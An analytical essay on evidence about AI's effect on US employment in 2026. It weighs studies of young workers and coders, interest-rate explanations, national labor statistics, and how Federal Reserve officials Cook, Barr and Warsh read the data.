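Adjusting for education changes the result the most. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations directly, employment growth among young workers is 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. When they adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference falls to 9 points and is barely statistically significant.

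It is unclear which figure is closer to AI's effect. AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of that effect. But graduates may also be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, and the 18 points would then include problems unrelated to AI.

Remote work matters less in these data, where accounting for it reduces the difference from 18 to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, had found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI. The Stanford researchers applied the same method to ADP's records and found the reverse, so the answer seems to depend on the data.

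Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs also boomed before it fell. By mid-2020, it had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It had lost all of that gain by November 2022, and has lost another 17 points since. If the decline were only a correction of the boom, it should have stopped at the end of 2022. However, exposed and less exposed jobs were clearly on different paths before ChatGPT arrived.

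### Jobs that AI automates and jobs it assists

If AI is behind the gap, young people should have lost the most ground in jobs where AI does the work for people rather than helping them with it. Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude can be used to check this. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation when the user hands over the task, for example by asking for finished code, and as assistance when the user is learning, checking work or developing a draft with Claude.

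Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The difference was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. More assistance was not associated with a decline among the young, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties.

This is the Stanford study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would affect young people in precisely these occupations. One weakness is that the occupations with the most automation also use Claude the most, although the result controls for total use. Another is that the conversations don't show whether the person handing over a task is a manager who would otherwise have asked a junior colleague, or the junior colleague.

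### Employers outside the ADP sample

ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average firm, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, which covers workers at all kinds of employers, shows a much smaller gap among young workers. The table gives the difference in employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most and least exposed fifths, for ages 22 to 25.

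| | ADP (points) | American Community Survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree closely on offices, which suggests that young people did lose ground there. But in schools, hospitals and government, the national survey shows that exposed jobs for young people grew faster than other jobs. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or a consultancy may now do office work for a hospital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that moves to employers outside their sample could explain part of the gap.

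The survey also has problems, including a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights responses. Without the weights, the overall difference is −4 points instead of −2. Government employment records analyzed by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau also show young workers losing ground in industries exposed to AI, but those records do not include occupations.

### Companies that recruit people to install AI

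A high exposure score means that AI could do much of a job, not that the employer uses it. To try to identify employers that do use it, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then used a language model to pick out the 132,000 that sought someone to build generative AI into a company's work. They counted the 10,433 firms with at least one such advertisement as adopters. Adopters make up less than 4 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the jobs.

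Hosseini and Lichtinger tracked employment at these firms through LinkedIn profiles, classifying jobs as junior or senior by the job's level, not the worker's age. Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. Six quarters later, it was about 9 percent lower at adopters, relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to. The drop in junior employment is still about 9 percent when they compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, so a general downturn at the adopters can't explain it.

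As in the payroll study, the decline came from reduced hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave, but hiring fell by much more. Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, suggests a reason in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*. He argues that firms hired beginners mainly to train future seniors, rather than for their output, which seniors often had to redo. The beginners' work helped to pay for the training. If AI does that work, the training costs more and firms take on fewer trainees, but they have little reason to dismiss those they have already trained.

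The decline, however, began in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, only about 30 firms a month had posted their first AI job, so most of the 10,433 "adopters" had not yet adopted AI when their junior employment started to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger think companies may have stopped hiring for jobs that they expected AI to take over soon. But adopters are also much larger than other firms and four times as likely to be in the information sector, so something else may have affected them more.

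A separate test addresses this by tracking each firm from before to after it posted its first AI job. Junior employment shows no unusual trend before that posting, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is down 8 percent after eight quarters. I see no obvious other explanation for this pattern, but the data end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter figure can include only firms that posted their first AI job by early 2023.

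### Why other studies find no effect

Two studies that also measure adoption directly found almost nothing.

| | Country and period | Sign of AI use | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, to March 2025 | Advertisements for staff to install generative AI | Junior employment | About 9% lower |
| Liu and Webber | US, September 2023 to November 2025 | Census survey by industry; AI skills in a firm's advertisements | All job postings | No decline |
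| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, two years after ChatGPT | Surveys linked to official records | Earnings and hours | No effect larger than 2% |

Liu and Webber checked whether industries and firms that use more AI went on to post fewer jobs. They found no such decline among more than a million firms. If anything, AI adoption was associated with a rise in postings of about 0.1 percent. The industry results are less precise. For an industry where 10 percent of businesses use AI, one estimate is compatible with a change in postings six months later of anywhere from a 4 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

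The Board staff counted all of a firm's postings, so a company that replaced ten junior advertisements with ten senior ones would show no change. Liu and Webber say that firms may have made this kind of shift. Their data also start in September 2023, after much of the initial fall in junior hiring. Their results are good evidence that AI had not reduced total hiring at the firms using it, but little evidence of how it affected the hiring of beginners.

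The Danish study is harder to reconcile with the American ones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers reported being more productive. Yet earnings and hours had not changed, either for those workers or for whole workplaces. Employers had instead reorganized tasks, giving staff new work such as checking AI output.

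Part of the difference again comes from what the studies measure. If beginners work a tenth of a company's hours, a 9 percent cut in their hours lowers the total by 0.9 percent, well within the 2 percent that Humlum and Vestergaard can't rule out. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because they also saw early-career employment decline in Denmark and they did not trace the decline to AI in their comparison.

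A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, found results closer to the American pattern than to the Danish one. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. Like the Stanford study, the Swedish study compares occupations by exposure, so the Danish and American results may differ as much because of method as because of the two countries' labor markets.

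### The interest-rate objection

A month before Cook's speech, Iscenko and Curto Millet argued in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the Federal Reserve's rate increases had caused most of what the Stanford researchers saw. Both work for Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their evidence can be judged on its merits.

Iscenko and Curto Millet use 238 million job postings to show that openings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. The Fed began raising rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT's release. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Exposed jobs also lost more openings than other jobs in early 2020, when generative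 AI could not have been the reason.

They also doubt that companies could have adopted AI fast enough to explain the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers. Almost half of that fall had happened by June 2023, and OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT designed for large companies until that August.

One argument is that a hiring freeze across all ages can shrink only the youngest group of workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so the 22–25 group loses its 25-year-olds and gains no 22-year-olds. It shrinks by a quarter, even though nobody lost a job. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

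A hiring freeze could shrink the group aged 22 to 25 in both exposed and less exposed jobs. But many less exposed jobs, such as those in restaurants and warehouses, also employ people aged 18 to 21. When hiring stops there, 21-year-olds turn 22 and replace those who turn 26. The same freeze could therefore produce a 25 percent gap between exposed and less exposed jobs even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so aging may enlarge the gap but doesn't seem to cause it.

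Brynjolfsson and colleagues had replied to the point about interest rates on 9 February 2026, two weeks before Cook spoke. Using estimates of how employment in each occupation responded to past rate changes, they showed that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing costs but has little exposure to AI. In the later revision, accounting for rate sensitivity barely changes the 18-point difference between the most and least exposed jobs.

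The reply is weaker than it sounds because its sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how higher rates affected software firms and banks in 2022. The estimates also do not distinguish young workers from old. Hosseini and Lichtinger ran a different test and found no sign that junior employment at AI-adopting firms responds more strongly to unexpected rate changes, which somewhat supports the Stanford side.

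More importantly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. When they compare jobs within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. I think the most reasonable reading is that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom can explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023, while AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, because by then companies had better tools and more time to adopt them.

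Job postings give little support for a growing effect, though. In June 2026, New York Fed economists Audoly, Guerin and Topa reported in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* that openings in exposed occupations had begun falling behind before 2022, with no clear additional break after ChatGPT's release. They wrote on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the gap in postings stopped widening after 2023. The payroll gap, however, has kept growing, which the Stanford researchers regard as evidence against interest rates as the cause, since rates peaked long ago.

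Both can be true if hiring fell once and stayed low. For example, a company might hire 100 people aged 22 every year and keep them all, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. It might then cut hiring to 80 a year.

| Years after the cut | New hires that year | Workers aged 22–25 | Change since before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | |
| 1 | 80 | 380 | −5% |
| 2 | 80 | 360 | −10% |
| 3 | 80 | 340 | −15% |
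| 4 | 80 | 320 | −20% |
| 5 | 80 | 320 | −20% |

A single cut in hiring keeps lowering employment among young workers for four years, until the last people hired at the old rate turn 26. If employers made most of their cuts in 2022 and 2023, the payroll gap could still be widening in 2026 without any new effect from AI. It should level off by about 2027. If it keeps growing after that, hiring of beginners in AI-exposed jobs must have fallen further, and the interest-rate increases of 2022 will be a much less convincing explanation.

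## Why the effects might not show in national figures

Even the larger estimates of AI's effect on coders and young graduates are too small to stand out in the national unemployment rate, so Cook was justified in saying it was too soon to see the effects in the aggregate. A low unemployment rate is evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but it is compatible with a shortfall of half a million coding jobs. The effect may never appear in the unemployment rate if most of the people affected find other work.

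### The figures in February and in December

| | Latest on 24 February 2026 | Latest on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% (January) | 4.0% (November) |
| Unemployed people | 7.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Labor force participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Payroll jobs, change in the month | +130,000 (January) | −6,000 (November) |
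| Job openings rate | 4.0% (December 2025) | 4.6% (October) |

The January figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For November, the unemployment rate and payroll change come from Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, and the other household figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data. The openings rates come from Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, and include later revisions.

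Layoffs were low in February and remain so. The quickest measure is the weekly number of new claims for unemployment benefits. Since 2022 its four-week average has mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000, and it had fallen to 194,000 by 28 November, according to *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026). The last week's figure was 181,000, the lowest since 1969, though an economist quoted in *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautioned that seasonal adjustment around Thanksgiving may have affected it. Claims are also a poor guide to the second of Cook's signs, because a graduate who has never had a job generally can't claim benefits.

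Hiring is weak. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, or 3.4 percent of employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That was 104,000 fewer than in September, although openings rose. Irwin reports that finance and professional services led the rise. Both employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, so the rise is some evidence against a general collapse in demand for office workers, though it doesn't show that employers are filling those openings.

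The January jobs report also contained some hints that don't show up in the headline unemployment rate. The number of unemployed people had risen by about 500,000 over the year. The number out of work for at least 27 weeks rose by 386,000, while the number out of work for less than five weeks fell. That is what one would expect when people take longer to find jobs and layoffs stay low. The number of unemployed people who had never worked before rose by 19 percent, compared with 7 percent for all unemployed people.

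Among people aged 25 and over, the unemployment rate for those with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 2.3 to 2.9 percent that year, while the rate for those who had only finished high school rose from 4.4 to 4.5 percent. Monthly figures for groups like these are noisy, and nothing in the report links the changes to AI. But they show that unemployment among graduates can rise by 0.6 points while the national rate changes by only 0.3.

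### Half a million jobs in a labor force of 172 million

The Federal Reserve staff estimate, which is based on how much coder employment growth slowed, implies that about 500,000 more people would otherwise be working as coders. Suppose that every one of them had become unemployed. With the January labor force, the effect on the national unemployment rate would be:

500,000 ÷ 171.9 million = 0.29 percentage points

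The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points for a monthly change in the unemployment rate, at 90 percent confidence. (This assumes a rate of about 6 percent, so the margin is slightly narrower at today's lower rate.) The entire three-year effect would therefore be about as large as the smallest change the survey can reliably detect from one month to the next. Spread evenly over 36 months, it would add less than 0.01 points a month.

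A lasting rise of 0.3 points in the unemployment rate would eventually show up in averages over many months, but economists would still have to work out what caused it. The rate rose by 0.3 points in the year to January 2026 and fell by 0.3 points over the next ten months. Because movements like these happen for other reasons, nobody could identify AI's contribution from the national rate alone.

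The payroll survey has a similar problem. Half a million jobs over three years is about 14,000 a month, and the margin of error for a monthly change in payrolls is 122,000, nearly nine times as large. Routine revisions are also larger than 14,000 a month. When the Bureau published the November figures, it lowered its estimates of job growth in September and October by a combined 78,000. In February 2026, it had used tax records to lower its estimate of the number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000.

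Half a million looks much larger compared with job growth. The missing coder jobs accumulate at about 167,000 a year, and after revisions the whole economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025. Most of the missing coders presumably work in other occupations, so these figures don't mean that AI halved national job growth. But total employment has been growing so slowly that even a modest shock to one occupation could affect the total if the people who lost out did not find other work.

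If AI had put five million people out of work and they were all still looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 2.9 points higher than without AI. A rate of 4.0 percent would then imply a rate close to 1 percent without AI, which is not plausible. The national figures therefore rule out AI-driven unemployment on that scale, but not an effect a tenth as large.

### How a lost job can leave unemployment unchanged

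The calculation above assumes that everyone affected becomes and stays unemployed. The next table shows how the January figures would change if 500,000 people lost their jobs, under different assumptions about what they do next.

| What the 500,000 people do | Unemployment rate | Share of people with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs (actual January figures) | 4.28% | 59.83% |
| Look for work and don't find it | 4.57% | 59.65% |
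| Leave the labor force | 4.30% | 59.65% |
| Take other jobs | 4.28% | 59.83% |

If 500,000 displaced workers leave the labor force, for instance to study or retire early, the unemployment rate hardly changes, but the share of people with a job falls. If they move to other occupations instead, neither figure changes, even if they earn much less. This last case is a little optimistic, because a coder who takes a job as an analyst may keep someone else from getting it.

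Withdrawal from the labor force has recently had a large effect on the national rate, whatever its cause. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 in that time, but Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by about 1 million, so the number of people at work did not rise. Had participation stayed at its January rate of 62.5 percent, with the November share of people in work, unemployment would have been 5.1 percent:

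(62.5 − 59.3) ÷ 62.5 = 5.1%

This isn't an estimate of hidden unemployment, because many of the people who left the labor force don't want a job. An aging population also lowers participation every year. The Bureau updated its population estimates after the January report, so the months before and after are less comparable. Still, the fall in unemployment since Cook's speech is poor evidence that the labor market has become stronger or that AI has had no effect.

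Slower immigration can also offset an effect of AI on the unemployment rate in another way. Suppose the labor force normally grows by 1 million a year. To keep unemployment at 4 percent, the economy has to add 960,000 jobs a year, or 80,000 a month. If immigration slows and the labor force stops growing, the economy doesn't need to add any. Employers could then stop adding jobs, because of AI or for any other reason, without raising the unemployment rate. Cook had made a similar point about supply and demand in her Miami speech, though not about AI. The offset applies only to the average across occupations, since a shortage of roofers does little to help an unemployed programmer.

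The same slow job growth can therefore look like strength or weakness. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck with little hiring and little firing. Neither reading requires AI, and the report doesn't provide enough information to tell which is right.

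Researchers who follow individuals can find effects that these totals miss. In September, the Census Bureau published a working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), on new graduates whose majors prepare them for work exposed to AI. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates, and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The national unemployment rate doesn't measure earnings, and it excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work.

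The affected group is small relative to the labor force. If 500,000 people a year graduated in the most exposed majors, a 5-point drop in their employment rate would affect 25,000 people, or about 0.015 percent of the labor force. That would be a serious setback for them, but it would take about seven such years to raise the national unemployment rate by 0.1 points.

### Has the mix of occupations changed?

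Researchers can check directly whether people are moving between occupations. The best-known attempt comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee compared monthly data since ChatGPT's release with data from earlier periods, such as the spread of personal computers. They found little sign that AI had measurably changed the composition of the workforce, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. The first version appeared in October 2025, before Cook spoke.

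They measure change with a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of employment with its share in a starting month:

index = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

| | Share at the start | Share now | Difference, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Care work | 30% | 31% | 1 |
| Building work | 20% | 21% | 1 |

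The differences add up to 4. The formula halves that sum because each worker who changes occupation lowers one occupation's share and raises another's. The index is therefore 2 percent, which is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The index can detect a large reshuffling of the workforce, but it could easily miss the coder shortfall. Half a million people are 0.3 percent of the 164.5 million at work in January, so they can change the index by at most about 0.3 points.

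A shock that stops an occupation from expanding can also make the index lower than it would have been. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was growing much faster than total employment, so coders' share was rising and the occupational mix was changing. Since that growth slowed, their share has been much more stable. Some occupations may therefore have suffered even if the index is low.

According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the Yale researchers also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and that unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from exposed jobs. The first test is unlikely to detect an effect confined to young people, because a decline like the one the Dallas Fed found among young workers would lower the exposed jobs' national share by less than 0.1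 percentage points. The second test leaves out people who have never had a job.

The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lack of a clear link after almost four years is good evidence against a transformation of the whole workforce, but it adds much less to what we know about coders or beginners.

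### Comparing exposed workers with everyone else

A sharper test is to compare unemployment among workers with high and low exposure to AI. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group did this in *AI and Jobs* (2025), which also predates Cook's speech. They found that unemployment had risen less since 2022 among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. They did not find that exposed workers were leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations in unusual numbers.

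This test can detect smaller effects because the same number of unemployed people raises the unemployment rate more in a smaller group. A fifth of the labor force is about 34 million people. If 500,000 coders had all become unemployed, the rate in the most exposed fifth would have risen by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 points nationally, and the larger increase would be much harder to overlook. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most of the missing coders were unemployed former coders. It doesn't rule out the more likely possibility that they had found other work or had never got their first coding job.

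Kaymak's November 2026 study, which used later data, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI. The comparison may have changed since the earlier research, but a difference in how the researchers measured exposure could also explain part of the disagreement.

AI could also affect pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, looked for effects on both in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI by how people use Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

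AI probably did not cause all of this. The decline was concentrated among the lowest earners and was steepest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, while the highest earners saw no significant change. Coders are well paid and use AI more than almost anyone, so an effect should appear among them. Low-wage workers had received unusually large raises when staff were scarce after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could have slowed their pay growth even without AI.

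Some broad groups do show a large change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study work. According to the report, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment was 31.9 million, about 1.5 million below the level implied by its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not lost their jobs but were "not being hired in the first place".

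If all 1.5 million were unemployed, they would account for 0.9 points of a 4.0 percent unemployment rate, or more than a fifth of all unemployed people. Most of them probably have other jobs. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar employment would have followed its earlier trend for another six years. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. A decline of 700,000 is easy to see in white-collar employment but not in the national total, because other sectors grew by six times as much.

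### What employers report

Employers could in principle say directly whether AI has changed their need for staff. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, a speech at Stanford in May, Cook (2026) cited the Federal Reserve Banks' 2025 Small Business Credit Survey, in which the vast majority of participating small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs. This time Cook named her source, a publication dated 23 March, a month after the February speech.

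The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet cut labor costs at most small businesses. But AI can affect jobs without most businesses changing. The companies that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified as AI adopters were less than 4 percent of firms but had 16 percent of the jobs. If all of them had cut junior staff, at least 96 percent of firms could still truthfully have reported no change. Labor costs can also stay the same when a firm hires one experienced person instead of two beginners.

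Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI attract more attention. The best known comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks companies' announcements of job cuts. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022. The total for the year through November was 692,510, down 41 percent from the same period of 2025.

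Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 percent, to AI. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives that figure along with the same firm's totals for longer periods. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, up 160 percent on a year earlier, and 214,218 since the count began in 2023.

| | Job cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
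|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

These are large shares of the announced cuts but a small part of all job loss. Applications for unemployment benefits in the last week of November were at their lowest level since 1969, but they still outnumbered the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in eleven months. If all 214,218 people had lost their jobs and were still unemployed, they would add about 0.12 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

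The count may exaggerate AI's role, since executives have a motive to blame it. Announced cuts are also only plans. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so many of those jobs will exist for years, and some may go when people retire. A few big companies can also dominate a month's total. The November figure was more than sixteen times the October one, an increase that four weeks of improvement in AI can hardly explain.

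The attributions may be spreading beyond technology companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and linking it to long-term plans. Those links make the companies' reasons more specific but don't verify them.

Challenger's count can also be too low. Companies may describe a cut as restructuring to avoid bad publicity, even if AI made it possible. More importantly, a company that cut its hiring without laying anyone off, as adopters of GitHub Copilot did in Raymond and Dillon's study, would add nothing to Challenger's count, unemployment claims or the layoff rate, no matter how many beginners it turned away.

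## How the Federal Reserve and others read the evidence

Cook and Barr saw signs in 2026 that AI was affecting particular groups of workers, but neither saw much effect on the labor market as a whole. Fed officials differed more over what AI would do to interest rates. The first press reports of Cook's speech left out much of her caution.

### What the first reports kept

Reuters and Bloomberg each reported about half of the paragraph in which Cook set out her evidence, and they chose different halves.

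| Cook's point | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the transition has emerged | Yes | No |
| It is too soon to see effects in the aggregate | No | No |
| Demand for coders has declined | Yes, as "changes" in coding occupations | No |
| Graduates' unemployment has risen | Only as difficulty finding entry-level jobs | Yes |
| Overall unemployment is low and layoffs are subdued | No | Yes |
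| The transition's course and intensity are unknown | No | No |

Reuters reported that the transition had begun and mentioned both signs, but it left out all the qualifications, including that national unemployment was low. Curran, writing for Bloomberg, quoted Cook on graduates as part of the latest data, which had "reinforced the view that conditions were stabilizing", although Cook had offered the graduates' unemployment rate as a sign of upheaval.

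The most serious omission in both reports is the caveat that it was too soon to see effects in the aggregate. Without it, a reader could easily mistake a claim about two groups for a claim about the whole labor market. Both opened with the warning that rate cuts might not help, probably the most newsworthy part for investors. That warning was about a possible future rise in unemployment, but Bloomberg's headline, which refers simply to "AI-Driven Job Loss", could suggest that the losses were already happening.

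Shorter summaries also varied. Newsquawk's *Fed's Cook (voter) says neutral rate could fall over time*, a bulletin for traders, included the low unemployment rate, the subdued layoffs and Cook's uncertainty about what would follow. In a table of officials' views on AI, the investment-research firm Yardeni Research (2026) reported her as saying that displacement was "likely to precede creation", though she had said only that it "may". The same entry described demand for coders as "declining", although postings for software developers had risen slightly over the year before she spoke.

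Stocks fell sharply the day before Cook's speech, after a little-known firm, Citrini Research, published a report on the risks AI posed to parts of the world economy. Fed Governor Christopher Waller, speaking at a separate event on 24 February, said the report overstated the potential effect on employment. "AI is a tool," Curran quoted him as saying. "It's not going to replace us as human beings." Waller's rejection of a forecast of large future job losses is compatible with Cook's view that AI had already affected two groups.

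### Cook in May and September

Cook sounded more tentative when she spoke at Stanford on 27 May. She said that AI-related job loss could come before job gains, but that "we do not have conclusive evidence of this occurring yet". She also said that "we could be approaching" the largest reorganization of work in generations, whereas in February she had said that "we appear to be approaching" it. She did not repeat either of the two signs she had cited in February.

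She concentrated on the national figures instead. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in April, the same as in January, and had not changed on net since the previous summer. New claims for unemployment benefits were low despite some well-publicized layoffs. Cook thought the labor market could easily get worse, but the first reason she gave was the conflict in the Middle East. She suggested that uncertainty might be one reason firms were hiring so little. Many economists blame the same weak hiring for recent graduates' difficulties, so her suggestion is a possible non-AI explanation for part of those difficulties.

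In a speech at Oakland Tech Week on 28 September, Cook said there was limited evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption in the labor market, according to Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. She also said that unemployment had been trending down and that the labor market was roughly in balance and slowly improving. She thought the labor market could withstand further interest rate increases.

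The September statement is consistent with the February one. Cook had said from the start that effects "in the aggregate" were not yet visible, and "widespread disruption" means much the same thing.

Cook's May speech is harder to reconcile with her February one. In February, she said that a transition had "commenced" in which jobs might disappear before new ones arrived. In May, she said there was no conclusive evidence of that sequence. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since there can be some evidence of a change without conclusive evidence, and employers can begin to reorganize work before there is a net loss of jobs. But someone who heard only the May speech would not have guessed that Cook thought the transition had begun.

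The data on her two signs had not improved enough to explain the change. Unemployment among recent graduates had barely changed by March. Crane and Soto had meanwhile published their estimate of a large slowdown in coder employment, which if anything strengthened the case. Cook gave no reason for the change. She may have wanted to be more careful, or she may have left out the two groups because she was explaining an interest-rate decision, which depends on the whole economy.

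In May she also described an opposite effect of AI, saying that wages in specialized construction trades had picked up notably and linking rising costs to the building of data centers. If AI raises demand for electricians while reducing it for junior programmers, national employment may hardly change, but few of the programmers can quickly retrain as electricians.

By autumn, Cook was more worried about AI's effect on prices. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* that on 1 October she called inflationary pressure from the AI build-out one of her main concerns for 2027. Inflation on the measure the Fed targets was 3.4 percent in August, well above its 2 percent goal.

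### Barr on young workers

In his speech on 17 February, Barr cited the payroll research that found an effect on early-career workers, but he said there was little evidence so far that AI was driving up overall unemployment, according to investingLive, a financial news site.

"For these workers, the short run may have long-term consequences," he said, as quoted in Fortune's *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (2026). He was referring to evidence that people who start their careers in a weak labor market earn less for years afterwards.

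The phrase in Fortune's headline comes from one of several scenarios Barr set out, the one in which companies adopt AI very quickly. He was not describing the labor market in February. He thought conditions were stabilizing then, but he called the balance delicate. Employers were creating almost no jobs, the labor force was barely growing and few people were being fired, so a shock could push up unemployment whether or not AI was involved.

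National Mortgage News' *Fed Gov. Barr says AI may cause 'dislocations' in labor force* quoted Barr as saying on another occasion that a small effect, "not a lot", might be starting to show in some sectors' job figures. Campbell (2026), in *Barr*, reports that on 29 September, a day after Cook's Oakland speech, he said AI had not yet had a material impact on the labor market. He still urged governments and businesses to prepare.

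Barr gave his fullest assessment on 12 November at Yale. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and even some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But he also saw signs that AI might be replacing labor in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers". Cook had said something similar in February, with less emphasis on age and more on coding.

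Reuters also reported that workers' share of national income had fallen to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Barr worried that AI would push it down further if a few companies captured most of the gains. The figure is weak evidence of what AI has done already, because the decline began long before companies were using language models. The share had stayed between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century.

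### Jefferson, Warsh and the task force

Other officials used the labor-market data less. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson spoke about productivity on 13 November. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that Jefferson argued that if AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, firms will want to borrow more to invest, which would raise interest rates even if inflation falls. That argument does not depend on what is happening to coders and graduates.

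Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May, had been more hopeful that AI would allow lower rates. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, the economy can grow faster without adding to inflation. In *In Our Time*, a speech at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference on 28 August, Warsh (2026) asked whether the use of AI models would be "complementary or competitive to labor" and what AI would mean for workers and for the Fed's employment goal. He left both questions open.

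On 16 November, Warsh said that AI could lead to widespread job loss and that Fed staff had begun working through different scenarios. Rugaber noted that Warsh spent more time on the risks than in earlier speeches. Like Barr when he presented his scenarios in February, Warsh was warning about what might happen, not judging the existing data.

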